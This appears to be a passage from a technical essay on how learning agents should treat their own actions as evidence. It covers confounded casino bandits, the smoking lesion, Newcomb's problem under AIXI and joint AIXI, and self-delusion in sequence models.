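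The construction fails when a perfect predictor responds to what the agent would have done in a situation that never arises. Suppose both boxes are transparent and the predictor leaves the larger one empty because it expects the agent to take both if it sees the larger one full. An agent that would have left the 1 behind never sees the full box, so it never contradicts the forecast and never receives Nirvana. This environment is therefore its worst case, and its willingness to leave the 1 behind earns it nothing. If the predictor occasionally filled the box by mistake, the agent could sometimes prove the forecast wrong. The environment would then no longer be its worst case, and the agent would learn to leave the 1 behind.

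## A bandit whose choices share a hidden cause with the payoffs

An action can be correlated with its reward even if nobody predicts or inspects the agent, because a hidden cause may influence both, like the parasite in the kitten example. Statisticians call such a cause an unobserved confounder. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) adds one to the bandit problem, in which a player chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. In the paper's version, the same hidden conditions influence both the player's reasons for choosing a machine and that machine's odds, whereas in an ordinary bandit problem the two are unrelated.

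### The casino

A casino has two machines, M1 and M2. In each round the gambler is equally likely to be drunk or sober, and the machines' lights are equally likely to be blinking or off. The casino has discovered that sober gamblers choose M1 when the lights are off and M2 when the lights are blinking, while drunk gamblers do the opposite. The gamblers don't know this. Sensors in the machines detect whether the gambler is drunk, and the casino sets the chances of winning accordingly.

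| Gambler and lights | Gambler's inclination | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights off | M1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, lights blinking | M2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, lights off | M2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, lights blinking | M1 | 20% | 40% |

The four rows are equally likely. A gambler who follows the inclination wins 10% of the time when sober and 20% when drunk, which averages 15%. A gambler who tosses a coin wins 30% of the time, the average of all eight chances. A gambler who always plays the machine they are not inclined to play wins 50% of the time when sober and 40% when drunk, which averages 45%. This is the highest rate possible, because that machine has the better odds in every row. Bareinboim and colleagues report the 15% and the 30%, and the 45% follows from their payout table.

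In the story, the law requires a win rate of at least 30%. A state inspector recruits gamblers, assigns each to a machine at random and measures a win rate of exactly 30%. The casino passes the inspection, although its ordinary customers win half as often.

### Why ordinary exploration fails

A standard bandit algorithm chooses a machine according to how often each has won, so its choice is unrelated to the gambler's state or the lights in the current round. When it plays M1, the gambler is inclined towards M1 half of the time, when the chance of winning is 15%, and towards M2 the other half, when it is 45%. The average is 30%, and it is the same for M2. Bareinboim and colleagues tried several standard algorithms, including ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, and none chose the better machine more often than a coin toss would.

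A more sophisticated learner with the same record would do no better. Past rounds contain no information about whether the present gambler is drunk, so any program that sees only past actions and rewards, even AIXI, wins 30% of the time whatever it does. Watching the ordinary customers doesn't help either, because they win 15% of the time on both machines.

Experimenters usually randomise to remove the influence of hidden causes. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of doctors who prescribe an expensive drug mainly to wealthy patients, many of whom would have recovered without it. The doctors' records therefore overstate the drug's benefit, and a trial that assigns it at random corrects the error. But random assignment measures only the drug's average effect. In the casino, the average effect is the same for both machines, and the useful information is in the gambler's inclination,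 which random assignment discards.

### Recording the inclination

The remedy is to interrupt the agent just before it acts. The agent notes which machine it was about to play and looks up its estimated win rates for both machines in past rounds with that inclination. It then makes its final choice, observes whether it wins, and updates only the entry for that pair of inclination and action. With enough trials of each pair, the entries approach these values:

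| | Plays M1 | Plays M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inclined towards M1 | 15% | 45% |
| Inclined towards M2 | 45% | 15% |

The agent learns to go against its inclination without finding out about the alcohol or the lights, because the inclination depends on both and so serves as a substitute for them. Bareinboim and colleagues call this rule the regret decision criterion, because the agent asks whether it would regret doing what it is about to do.

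In the published NIPS reviews of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, one reviewer suggested an even simpler learner whose two options are "follow the inclination" and "go against it". Like the grid learner, it scores whole policies, and it would soon find that following the inclination wins 15% of the time and going against it wins 45%. It needs access to its inclination when it acts but does not have to store it.

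With two machines, an agent can calculate the 45% before it has deliberately gone against an inclination. Suppose it knows that M2 wins 15% of the time when people choose it freely and 30% of the time when a coin assigns it. Half of the people the coin sends to M2 were inclined to play it anyway, and they win 15% of the time. If x is the win rate of the other half, then 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × x = 30%, so x is 45%. The agent needs to know which results came from free choices and which from coin tosses, but not which machine each person in the coin-toss rounds was inclined to play.

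This shortcut fails with more machines. *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* (Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim, 2017) describes a casino with four, where gamblers win 20% of the time by following their inclination and 40% by choosing at random. These two averages imply that each machine pays out about 47% of the time when the gambler was inclined to play a different one. But the agent can't work out from them that this figure combines rates of 30%, 50% and 60%, depending on the inclination. To win 60% of the time, the agent has to learn which machine to play for each inclination, so it needs a table with 16 entries.

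### The simulations

Bareinboim and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of the two-machine casino, each lasting 1,000 rounds. They compared three versions of Thompson sampling, which here acts on randomly drawn estimates of the win rates. For each version, they measured regret, the shortfall in wins relative to a player who knows the gambler's state and the lights.

| Version of Thompson sampling | Regret in the original casino | Regret with altered odds |
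|---|---|---|
| Ignores the inclination | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Keeps a separate record for each inclination | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Also uses data from ordinary gamblers | 0.9 | 4.7 |

The regret of 150.5 is close to the 150 expected from a coin toss, which wins 15 percentage points less often than the best policy over 1,000 rounds. The problem also arises when the machines are not tied. Under the altered odds, M1 looks better among gamblers who choose freely (40% against 15%), while M2 looks slightly better under random assignment (37.5% against 35%). The best policy is still to go against the inclination every time, which wins 45% of rounds.

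The third version, Causal Thompson Sampling, starts with the win rates of people who followed their inclinations, so it mainly has to learn what happens when it goes against its own. It also lowers the score of whichever option currently looks worse. A NIPS reviewer asked why the version with separate records did not get the same data. The difference in data does make the comparison uneven, but it affects only the last step of the improvement. Recording the inclination alone removes more than nine-tenths of the regret in the original casino.

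In the four-machine casino, Forney and colleagues also used results from randomised trials. For each machine, the average win rate under random assignment must equal the weighted average of its win rates under the four inclinations, so a result for one inclination helps the agent estimate the others. This reduced regret over 3,000 rounds from 65.0 with the earlier method to 42.2. *Counterfactual Randomization* (Forney and Bareinboim, 2019) extends the approach to clinical trials, where randomising treatments also discards information about hidden factors that could help doctors choose treatments for individual patients.

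### Whether the learner needs a causal model

A NIPS reviewer objected that if the agent can observe its intention, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, in which the player gets relevant information before each choice. Bareinboim and colleagues agreed that standard contextual bandit algorithms can solve it and said that their approach needs no modelling assumptions. AIXI could solve it too if its percepts included the inclination before each choice. A short environment program that satisfies the chronological condition could then make the odds depend on whether the action matches the inclination.

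The learner therefore needs to record one more variable, but it doesn't need a causal graph. The reason for choosing this variable, though, came from causal analysis. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that not every variable is a suitable context and that recognising a suitable one usually requires knowledge of how the data arise. A learner without such knowledge could record many internal signals and keep those that improve its predictions, but it would miss any useful signal it never receives, and each extra signal would divide its data among more entries. If the inclination were irrelevant, an agent with four machines would have to learn 16 values instead of four, with no benefit.

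Raghavan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making*, prove that the best strategy that takes the agent's natural choice into account does at least as well as the best standard strategy, but their algorithm for finding that strategy requires a known causal structure. They also describe experiments that change how only one part of the environment perceives an action or attribute. For example, a system that issues speeding tickets might respond directly to a car's colour, or drivers might speed more in cars of that colour. Giving drivers random cars would not separate these explanations, but editing the colour in the video footage would, because the speed stays the same. Someone has to know the causal structure to see that the edit affects only the direct route from colour to ticket.

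Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, doubt that a program learning from its own experience would face the gambler's problem. In their example, a hockey player shoots near the goal only when healthy and scores on half of those shots. A coach who cannot see the player's health might expect the same success from ordering anyone near the goal to shoot. If half of the players are injured and injured players never score, only a quarter of these shots will go in. The player does not make this mistake, because the player takes health into account when deciding whether to shoot. Schulte and Poupart argue that a program is like the player, because its interface defines its possible inputs and therefore the causes of its outputs. If it records all of these inputs, the rewards that follow an action in a given situation measure the action's effect. They consider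 it unlikely that a program would be unaware of what influences its choices, as a drunk gambler may be.

This is a good reason to expect fewer hidden causes in software than in people, but it does not rule them out. A large system may compute its inclination in one component and estimate rewards in another that never receives the same inputs. The program's code and random-number seed also help determine its actions, but need not be among its inputs. Schulte and Poupart allow hidden randomness in the agent's choice as long as it affects nothing else. A predictor that knows the seed violates this condition, because the seed then determines both the agent's action and the content of the box.

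A learning agent also has to decide what counts as its inclination. Forney and colleagues define it as the action that would result from the current hidden conditions if nothing intervened. In the simulations, a fixed formula generates this action, so learning never changes it. But suppose a sober gambler learns to play M2 when the lights are off and eventually feels drawn to M2 from the start. If the gambler still follows the old rule of doing the opposite, he will choose M1, which wins only 10% of the time. The rule works only if the inclination comes from a part of the agent that learning doesn't change.

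### The smoking lesion

Philosophers have debated the same issue using a hypothetical case in which smoking is enjoyable and does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke. According to *Smoking Lesion*, an online discussion, causal evaluation recommends smoking and a simple form of evidential evaluation recommends abstaining, so the verdicts differ as they did for the kitten.

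The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that evidential evaluation, properly applied, also recommends smoking. On his account, a hidden cause influences a deliberate act through the agent's beliefs and desires. A rational agent knows its beliefs and desires when it decides, so it has already taken into account whatever they reveal about the hidden cause, and the act provides no further evidence. Philosophers call this the "tickle defence", after the feeling by which the agent might notice its desire.

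For example, in an invented population of 1,000 people, 200 have the lesion, and 150 of those 200 have a craving to smoke. Of the 800 without the lesion, 100 have the craving. In both groups, 80% of people with the craving smoke, as do 10% of those without it.

| | Smokers with the lesion | Non-smokers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| People with the craving | 120 of 200 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
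| People without the craving | 5 of 75 (7%) | 45 of 675 (7%) |
| Everyone | 125 of 275 (45%) | 75 of 725 (10%) |

Someone who knows only the totals would take smoking as strong evidence of the lesion. But once a person notices a craving, their chance of having the lesion is 60% whether or not they smoke. Similarly, once the agent in the casino has recorded an inclination towards M1, its final choice is no further evidence about the alcohol or the lights, so causal and evidential evaluation both favour M2.

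The main objection is that the lesion might affect how people reason as well as what they want. Suppose that 90% of people with the craving and the lesion smoke, compared with 40% of those with the craving alone. Among people with the craving, 135 of the 175 smokers (77%) would then have the lesion, but only 15 of the 75 non-smokers (20%). Smoking would still be evidence of the lesion for someone who knew about the craving. A participant in *The Smoking Lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, another online discussion, replies that the question is then ill defined, because the lesion may prevent people from carrying out some strategies. Eells's defenders can also say that the agent should observe itself again later, when it has nearly reached a decision.

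The later observation captures more of the lesion's influence but leaves the agent less to decide. If the recorded inclination always matched the action, the agent would have no data on going against it. A learner can avoid this by sometimes flipping a coin to choose its action after recording its inclination. Among people with the craving, the lesion would then be as common in those assigned to smoke as in those assigned to abstain. Given the same record, a learner that used only the coin-flip rounds would find smoking harmless, as causal evaluation does, while one that used all the rounds would associate smoking with cancer and abstain, as evidential evaluation recommends.

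Recording the inclination can also make an agent do worse in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the transparent box holds 5, and the predictor puts 10 in the opaque box if the agent is inclined to take only that one. An agent with this inclination gets 10 by taking one box and 15 by taking both. An agent inclined to take both gets 0 by taking one and 5 by taking both. An agent that keeps separate entries for each inclination will therefore learn to always take both boxes. If learning does not affect its inclinations, it gains 5 whenever it overrides an inclination to take one box. But if it gradually becomes inclined to do what it usually does, the predictor will stop filling the opaque box and the agent will end up with 5 per round. An agent that mostly followed its inclinations but did not record them would average close to 10 for taking one box and 5 for taking both, so it would learn to take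 one.

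## Joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions together with its percepts

The gambler in the casino does better by recording one more signal before each choice. Joint AIXI keeps the same history as AIXI but treats the actions in it differently. AIXI's hypotheses take the agent's actions as inputs and predict only the percepts. In joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter define and analyse, each hypothesis is a program without inputs that prints the whole history, actions included. The agent therefore has a probability for its own next action as well as for the next percept. To evaluate an action, it conditions on that action as it would on an observation and works out which percepts are then likely. (One participant in the 2014 debate assumed that AIXI already worked this way.)

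Suppose joint AIXI has these beliefs about a single game of Newcomb's problem:

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 0.005 | 0.495 |

To condition on taking one box, the agent keeps the first row and divides each entry by the row's total, 0.5. The box is then full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth $990,000. The second row gives a probability of 0.01 that the box is full, so two-boxing is worth $11,000. An agent that holds the content of the box fixed uses the column totals instead. Each total is 0.5, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000.

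Both calculations use the same four numbers. But the second also assumes that the action cannot affect the columns, which nothing in the table supports. An agent that has learned only the table can condition on its action, but it has no reason to hold the box fixed.

### Planning several steps ahead

Everitt and colleagues extend evidential and causal evaluation to agents that make a series of choices. Their agent has a model that gives probabilities for a hidden state s, its own actions and its percepts. Let h be the history so far, a the next action and π the policy for the rest of the agent's life. The agent can calculate the probability of the next percept e in three ways:

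- Conditioning on the action: Σ over s of P(s | h, a) × P(e | s, h, a)
- Conditioning on the policy: Σ over s of P(s | h, π) × P(e | s, h, π)
- Intervening on the action: Σ over s of P(s | h) × P(e | s, h, a)

The agent conditions on a policy by discarding every possible future in which it departs from that policy. Under each rule, it calculates an action's value by multiplying each percept's probability by the sum of that percept's reward and the value of continuing with the policy, then adding the results for all percepts.

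Past actions are part of h, so they count as evidence under all three rules. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same result as intervening on the next action, because an intervention is never evidence about the hidden state. They also require the model to give every action a positive probability, because conditioning on an event with zero probability is undefined.

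In one of their examples, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, its policies have these values:

| Policy | Conditioning on the action | Conditioning on the policy | Intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
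| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Choosing to look gives no evidence about what is in the box, so an agent that conditions on its actions expects to find the box full half the time. An agent that conditions on its policy values "look, then take one box" at $990,000, because its later one-boxing already counts as evidence. But it would not follow this policy, because once it had seen the million, it would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Everitt and colleagues accept only policies that the agent will still prefer at every step, so under both kinds of conditioning the agent chooses not to look and takes one box. An agent that conditions on its actions would pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking. An agent that intervenes takes both boxes and is indifferent to looking.

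When the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, joint AIXI cannot avoid seeing what they contain before it chooses. In a single game it therefore takes both boxes, even though, unlike AIXI, it has hypotheses in which the content of the box matches its coming choice. In a series of games, leaving the $1,000 behind may still be evidence that later boxes will be full.

In another example, the agent can sign a contract before the predictor makes its prediction. The contract costs $300,000 and fines the agent $2,000 if it takes both boxes, so the predictor expects an agent that signs to take only one. Signing and then one-boxing is worth $700,000 under every decision rule. An agent that intervenes will sign, because its best alternative is two-boxing without the contract, which it values at $501,000. An agent that conditions on its action or policy will refuse, because it expects $990,000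 from one-boxing without the contract.

The two kinds of conditioning lead to different choices only in an extended version of the kitten problem. The agent has the parasite with probability 0.5 and will lose 10 if it is infected and untreated. A doctor will remove the parasite for a fee of 4. If the agent doesn't see the doctor, it always meets a kitten when healthy and does so 20% of the time when infected. Petting a kitten is worth 1, but infected agents do it 80% of the time and healthy ones 20%, so an evidential agent would leave the kitten alone. An agent that conditions on its next action expects to lose about 4.3 if it skips the doctor, so it pays the fee. An agent that conditions on its whole policy treats its future choice not to pet the kitten as evidence that it is healthy. It estimates the probability of infection at 35% and the expected loss at about 3.5, so it skips the doctor.

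The 35% figure depends on an odd feature of the model. An infected agent that meets no kitten still takes a second action, which has no effect, and the model gives each of its two options a probability of one half. Conditioning on the policy therefore discards half of the histories in which the agent is infected and meets no kitten. Without this second action, the probability of infection would be 51%, and the agent would pay the doctor. Everitt and colleagues consider whether an agent could make rain seem less likely by planning to do something improbable if it rained. They answer that it usually could not, because it would not want to carry out the plan when the rain came. Here, though, the second action has no effect, so the agent has no reason to avoid carrying it out.

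### When the rules agree

Conditioning on an action gives the same result as intervening on it if the action is no evidence about the hidden state, as when the model has only one hidden state. The results also match when the hidden state has two independent parts, one for how the agent acts and another for how the environment responds. Wyeth and Hutter apply this to AIXI by weighting each pair of policy and environment by the product of their separate weights. The agent's actions then change its beliefs about its own policy but not about the environment, and its predictions of percepts match those of ordinary AIXI up to a constant factor in the weights.

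Conditioning on the policy can still give a different result, because the planned actions may be more probable after some percepts than after others. All three rules agree if the model also treats the agent's actions as fair coin tosses, unrelated to anything else in the history.

An intervening agent's choice can depend on what its model treats as the hidden state. If the hidden state in Newcomb's problem is the content of the box, the agent takes both boxes. If the model instead has only one possible hidden state, and the content matches the action with probability 0.99 by chance, the agent takes one box. Both models assign the same probability to every history, so a longer history would not help the agent choose between them. Everitt and colleagues say that nobody has a general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state. An agent that conditions on its action or its policy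 avoids the problem, because it needs only a joint distribution over histories and so makes the same choice with either model.

### How an action changes the weights

When joint AIXI considers an action, it updates the weights of its hypotheses as if the action had already happened. Suppose hypothesis i has an initial weight wᵢ and gives the history h followed by action a a probability of Pᵢ(h, a). Its new weight is

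wᵢ × Pᵢ(h, a), divided by the sum over all hypotheses j of wⱼ × Pⱼ(h, a).

Suppose joint AIXI has two hypotheses with equal weights. Under the first, the box is full and the agent takes one box with probability 0.99. Under the second, the box is empty and the agent takes both with probability 0.99. Together they produce the table of beliefs above. When the agent considers one-boxing, the weight of the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.99, and when it considers two-boxing, that weight falls to 0.01. The action doesn't affect the box under either hypothesis, so the whole $980,000 difference in the box's expected content comes from the change in weights. If AIXI had the same two hypotheses about the box, their weights would stay at 0.5 whichever action it considered, and AIXI would take both boxes.

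Predicting actions together with percepts could reverse AIXI's choice in the single game it plays after watching 1,000 others. For AIXI, simulating the predictor in detail counted against one-boxing, because a program needed about 30 extra bits to connect the action input to the forecast. Joint AIXI's programs have no action input, and their simulations can include the agent's own machine. The forecast and the choice both come from that machine's code, so a program needs no extra bits to make them match. No program can compute joint AIXI's choices exactly, but a hypothesis can still give them rough probabilities.

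The result also depends on how likely the agent thought the action was. Suppose the main hypothesis has 99% of the weight, gives one-boxing a probability of 1%, and treats the predictor as 99% accurate whichever choice the agent makes. The other 1% of the weight is on a hypothesis that a fault makes the agent choose at random and the box is empty. Conditioning on one-boxing raises the weight of the fault hypothesis from 1% to 34%, because one-boxing is much more likely under that hypothesis. The box is then full with a probability of 66%, so the agent still takes one box. But if the main hypothesis gives one-boxing a probability of only one in 100,000, conditioning on it leaves the box full with a probability of 0.2%. One-boxing is then worth about $2,000 and two-boxing about $11,000, so the agent takes both boxes.

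A joint AIXI that has taken both boxes many times could therefore keep doing so, because its record makes one-boxing look like a malfunction. AIXI can also get stuck two-boxing, but its record of two-boxing doesn't change the relative odds of its hypotheses about one-boxing.

Wyeth and Hutter say joint AIXI follows a kind of sequential evidential decision theory that conditions on actions. It plans several steps ahead, but at each step it conditions only on the actions up to that point, not on later ones it intends to take. They concede that this is arguably short-sighted.

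### An environment that repeats the action

Joint AIXI can fail to learn even a very simple environment. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and the reward always equals the action. Ordinary AIXI's mixture of hypotheses includes a short program that copies each action into the percept. If this program has a weight of one in 1,000, the mixture gives the correct percepts a total probability of at least one in 1,000 for any series of actions, however long. This total is the product of the probabilities at each step, so the probability of the correct next percept must approach 1.

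Joint AIXI's mixture has no such lower limit on the total probability it gives the correct percepts, given the actions, because its programs must output the actions as well as the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this probability falls to zero for some action sequences.

Their proof adapts an earlier result about Solomonoff's predictor. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, construct a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, but the predictor's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1. They rely on the fact that some programs stop printing, so the predictor gives some probability to the sequence ending.

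The construction starts with a number n and an empty string. A program computes ever-closer lower bounds on the predictor's probabilities. When it finds that adding one bit would give a string with probability above 2^(−n), it adds the other bit instead. Each addition discards more than 2^(−n) of the total probability, so the program must eventually stop adding bits, and neither continuation of the final string has probability above 2^(−n).

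The string itself is much more probable, because the program that builds it is short and needs only the value of n. After the last bit, this program searches forever and prints nothing more. For n = 30, about ten bits are enough to specify n. Ignoring constant factors, the predictor then assigns a probability of only about one in 500,000 that the string continues at all.

Lattimore and colleagues join strings of this kind for larger and larger n, then write each bit twice. For joint AIXI, the first copy of each bit is an action and the second is the percept. At infinitely many points, programs that print the history up to the latest action and then print nothing more make up more than some fixed share of the weight, so the probability of the correct percept keeps dropping below 1.

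The missing probability goes to the possibility that the history ends, not to the wrong percept. Lattimore and colleagues note that the correct bit always keeps at least some fixed probability. Someone who used the predictor only to guess the more likely bit would eventually guess correctly every time. The theorem therefore does not show that joint AIXI would choose badly in this environment. It also requires an uncomputable action sequence, which no ordinary program could produce.

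### Learning after normalisation

Solomonoff normalisation removes the failure because it leaves out the programs that have stopped producing output. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised predictor learns any computable rule that determines some of the bits in a sequence, even if the other bits follow no pattern.

In the repeating environment, a wrong percept breaks the copying rule, and a program can check where this first happens. Each program that prints a wrong percept can therefore be turned into one that stops right after its first error, having printed a single finite string. Programs that print exactly the history so far and stop have a vanishing share of the weight of all programs that print it, because most of that weight belongs to programs that can print more. Changing the last bit of a finite string hardly affects the weight of the programs that print it and stop.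 The wrong percept's probability relative to the correct one therefore shrinks to zero. Programs that print no next percept no longer count, so the probability of the correct percept approaches 1.

Wyeth and Hutter extend this to every deterministic environment among AIXI's hypotheses, as long as the interaction never ends. Their result applies to Newcomb's game with a predictor that never errs, but it covers only the forecasts for actions the agent takes and does not show how fast the agent learns. It does not apply to a predictor that is right 99% of the time, because that environment is stochastic. Lattimore and colleagues left the stochastic case open, and Wyeth and Hutter think a similar result is unlikely to hold there.

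*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves a stochastic version for a different predictor, one with a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. This predictor would learn that the box is full in 99% of one-boxing rounds, however the agent chose its actions. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that uses the known rule for the box and the predictor's own forecasts for everything else. Because of the oracle, this hypothesis belongs to the class the predictor learns from, so its advantage over the predictor is limited. If the rule's description and a constant totaled 100 bits, the predictor's forecast for the box would be off by more than 0.1 in at most about 3,500 rounds on average. The result also covers rules that give only a range for the probability, such as 98% to 100%. The stochastic version remains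 open for the ordinary predictor.

Wyeth and Hutter began their work because Wyeth could find no solid formal proof of the common claim that AIXI fails as an embedded agent, but their results do not settle how joint AIXI would behave. Solomonoff's usual guarantee applies only if a computable process generates the whole sequence, and joint AIXI's choices are not computable. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI would actually pick its own actions, and it might never produce a sequence on which it fails to learn. Nobody has proved whether it learns to act well in ordinary environments.

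### Separating the actions before averaging

Joint AIXI averages all its hypotheses about histories and then conditions the average on an action. Wyeth and Hutter briefly describe a mixture that instead conditions each hypothesis on the actions first, which turns it into an environment, and then averages the environments. The weights in this mixture depend only on how well each hypothesis predicted the percepts, given the actions.

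With the two equally weighted Newcomb hypotheses, considering one-boxing no longer changes the weights of "full box, usually takes one" and "empty box, usually takes both", so these hypotheses favour two-boxing by $1,000. But the average of the two is also a distribution over histories, so it counts as a third hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the box is still 99% likely to be full if the agent takes one box, which favours one-boxing by $979,000. With only these three hypotheses, the agent takes one box if the third has more than 1/980 of the weight. Wyeth and Hutter remark that the mixture seems to give some weight to both causal and evidential decision theory, while updating its weights by causal standards.

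One mixture dominates another if, whatever the actions, it always gives the percepts at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives them. The reversed mixture dominates both AIXI's and joint AIXI's. Combining AIXI's mixture with a policy of tossing a coin for each action gives a distribution over whole histories, so the combination is one of the reversed mixture's hypotheses. The reversed mixture dominates AIXI's because conditioning this hypothesis on the actions gives back AIXI's mixture. The reversed mixture therefore learns the environment that repeats the action, whatever the action sequence. Wyeth and Hutter do not work out how an agent using it would behave.

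Joint AIXI's mixture does not dominate AIXI's, because joint AIXI fails to learn on some action sequences. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate joint AIXI's either, since learning from actions should sometimes improve predictions. If joint AIXI's distribution over histories were computable, AIXI's hypotheses would include an environment with the same percept probabilities, and the conjecture would be false. But programs can only approximate this distribution from below. The conditional percept probabilities are ratios of probabilities from this distribution, and an estimate of a ratio can fall as well as rise, so the resulting environment may lie outside AIXI's hypotheses.

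### Predicting later actions instead of planning them

Joint AIXI's hypotheses predict its actions, but it still chooses all its later actions when it plans. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) considers an agent that chooses only its next action and predicts the later ones the same way it predicts percepts.

Predicting its own actions helps an agent that cannot always control what it does. In one example, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms because it plans as if it will behave properly this time. An agent that predicts its later actions can learn from its history that it misbehaves there, and stay out.

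The same caution can stop an agent from doing something it would do well. In another example, an agent wants to reach a neighbouring island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying put 0.8 and drowning 0. The agent jumps only if it thinks it is more than 80% likely to swim. If it starts out less confident, it stays on the first island and never gets the evidence that would correct its forecast. An agent that planned its later actions instead of predicting them would plan to swim, and so would jump.

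Ordinary joint AIXI is not guaranteed to learn to predict its own choices, so Wyeth gives his agent a reflective oracle. He tried to prove that such an agent acts almost optimally if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing in the same way. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions that its policy never takes.

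## Sequence models that mistake their own actions for evidence

Joint AIXI learns to predict actions from a history of its own choices. A sequence model, such as a large language model, also learns to predict what comes next, but usually from records of what people did. Developers can turn it into an agent by carrying out the actions it predicts. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* that such an agent can treat its own guesses as evidence about facts it has never observed. They call this error self-delusion.

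Their paper opens with an imagined chat between a customer and a fast-food bot. The bot says cheeseburgers are on the menu, the customer replies that the menu has tacos instead, and the bot agrees. The next time the customer asks, the bot says cheeseburgers again, because it has treated its own first answer as evidence about the menu.

### Two boxes and an expert

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from many records of which box the expert opened and what was inside.

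The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. The expert opens box 1 with probability 1 if the prize is there and with probability 0 otherwise, so once the expert has opened it,

P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

Now the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is. Its prediction gives each box a probability of 1/2, so it picks one at random. If it then conditions on its own choice as it would on the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in the box it picked, even though that box will contain a frog half the time.

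If the model treats its choice as an intervention, it removes the arrow from the prize's location to the choice. The factors 1 and 0, which describe how the expert chooses, drop out of the formula:

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2.

If the model finds a frog in box 1, it can still learn that the prize is in box 2. A model that conditions on its own choice can't learn this, because it gave the frog a probability of zero.

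The second calculation needs a causal graph. If opening a box caused the prize to be in it, the arrow would run from the choice to the location, and intervening would also give a probability of 1. The expert's records would look the same whichever way the arrow ran. AIXI avoids the error because its own actions never change the weights of its hypotheses.

### Growing more confident after a loss

Self-delusion can outweigh the evidence an agent observes. Ortega and colleagues use a bandit with five arms, in which the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model is given these figures but not which arm is best. Suppose it plays arm 3 first and wins nothing.

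| | Probability that arm 3 is best |
|---|---|
| Before the first round | 20% |
| After the loss, conditioning on its own choice | 33% |
| After the loss, treating its choice as an intervention | 8% |

The expert is six times as likely to play arm 3 if arm 3 is the best arm than if another arm is, while a loss on arm 3 is three times as likely if another arm is best. If a model plays arm 3, loses, and treats its own choice as the expert's, it therefore doubles the odds that arm 3 is the best arm rather than any given other arm.

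Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the model conditioned on its choices, it settled on the best arm in one run and on inferior arms in the other two. In one of those two, it played the same arm in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only five times. When it treated its choices as interventions, which is a form of Thompson sampling, it tried more arms at first and was mostly playing the best one by the end of all three runs. Six short runs are only an illustration, but they agree with the calculation.

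### Training with an expert on hand

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called "counterfactual teaching". In each training game, the trainer draws the hidden fact at random and tells the expert but not the model. The model predicts the expert's action and draws its own action from that prediction. The expert then reveals what it would have done, and the trainer penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that action. But the game continues from the model's action, which also goes into the history. For observations, the model learns to predict what actually happens.

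The model chose its actions in these histories without knowing the hidden fact, so the actions carry no information about it, and the model learns not to treat them as evidence. In the box game, it learns to expect a frog half the time. If it gets a second turn after finding a frog, it learns that the expert would open the other box.

This training requires an expert who knows the hidden fact and can advise on situations the model has got itself into, and a game that responds to the model's actions. Recorded games are not enough. If the expert opened box 1 in a recorded game and the model opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The trainer can't switch to a recording that begins with box 2, because the prize may have been in a different place in that game. More recordings wouldn't solve this problem. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered learning from demonstrations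 alone an open problem. Later methods depend on assumptions about the hidden variables. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) mentions a method that assumes these variables influence the expert's choices but not how the environment changes, and develops a more general method for experts who know only some of the variables.

The proof that counterfactual teaching works assumes that the hidden fact is independent of what the model will do. This assumption fails if a predictor hides the prize in the box the model is about to open. A model that trained by playing the game would find the prize every time and correctly learn to expect it. A model that calculated the effect of intervening from the expert's graph would still put the probability of finding the prize at 1/2 after finding it a thousand times. The expert's records alone cannot show which model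 is right, because they don't show whether the link between choice and prize will hold when somebody else chooses.

Even with an expert available, the model learns only to imitate someone who knows something it doesn't. Suppose it could pay a small fee to look inside a box before choosing. Looking would be worth the fee, but the model would not learn to do it, because the expert already knows what is inside and never needs to look.

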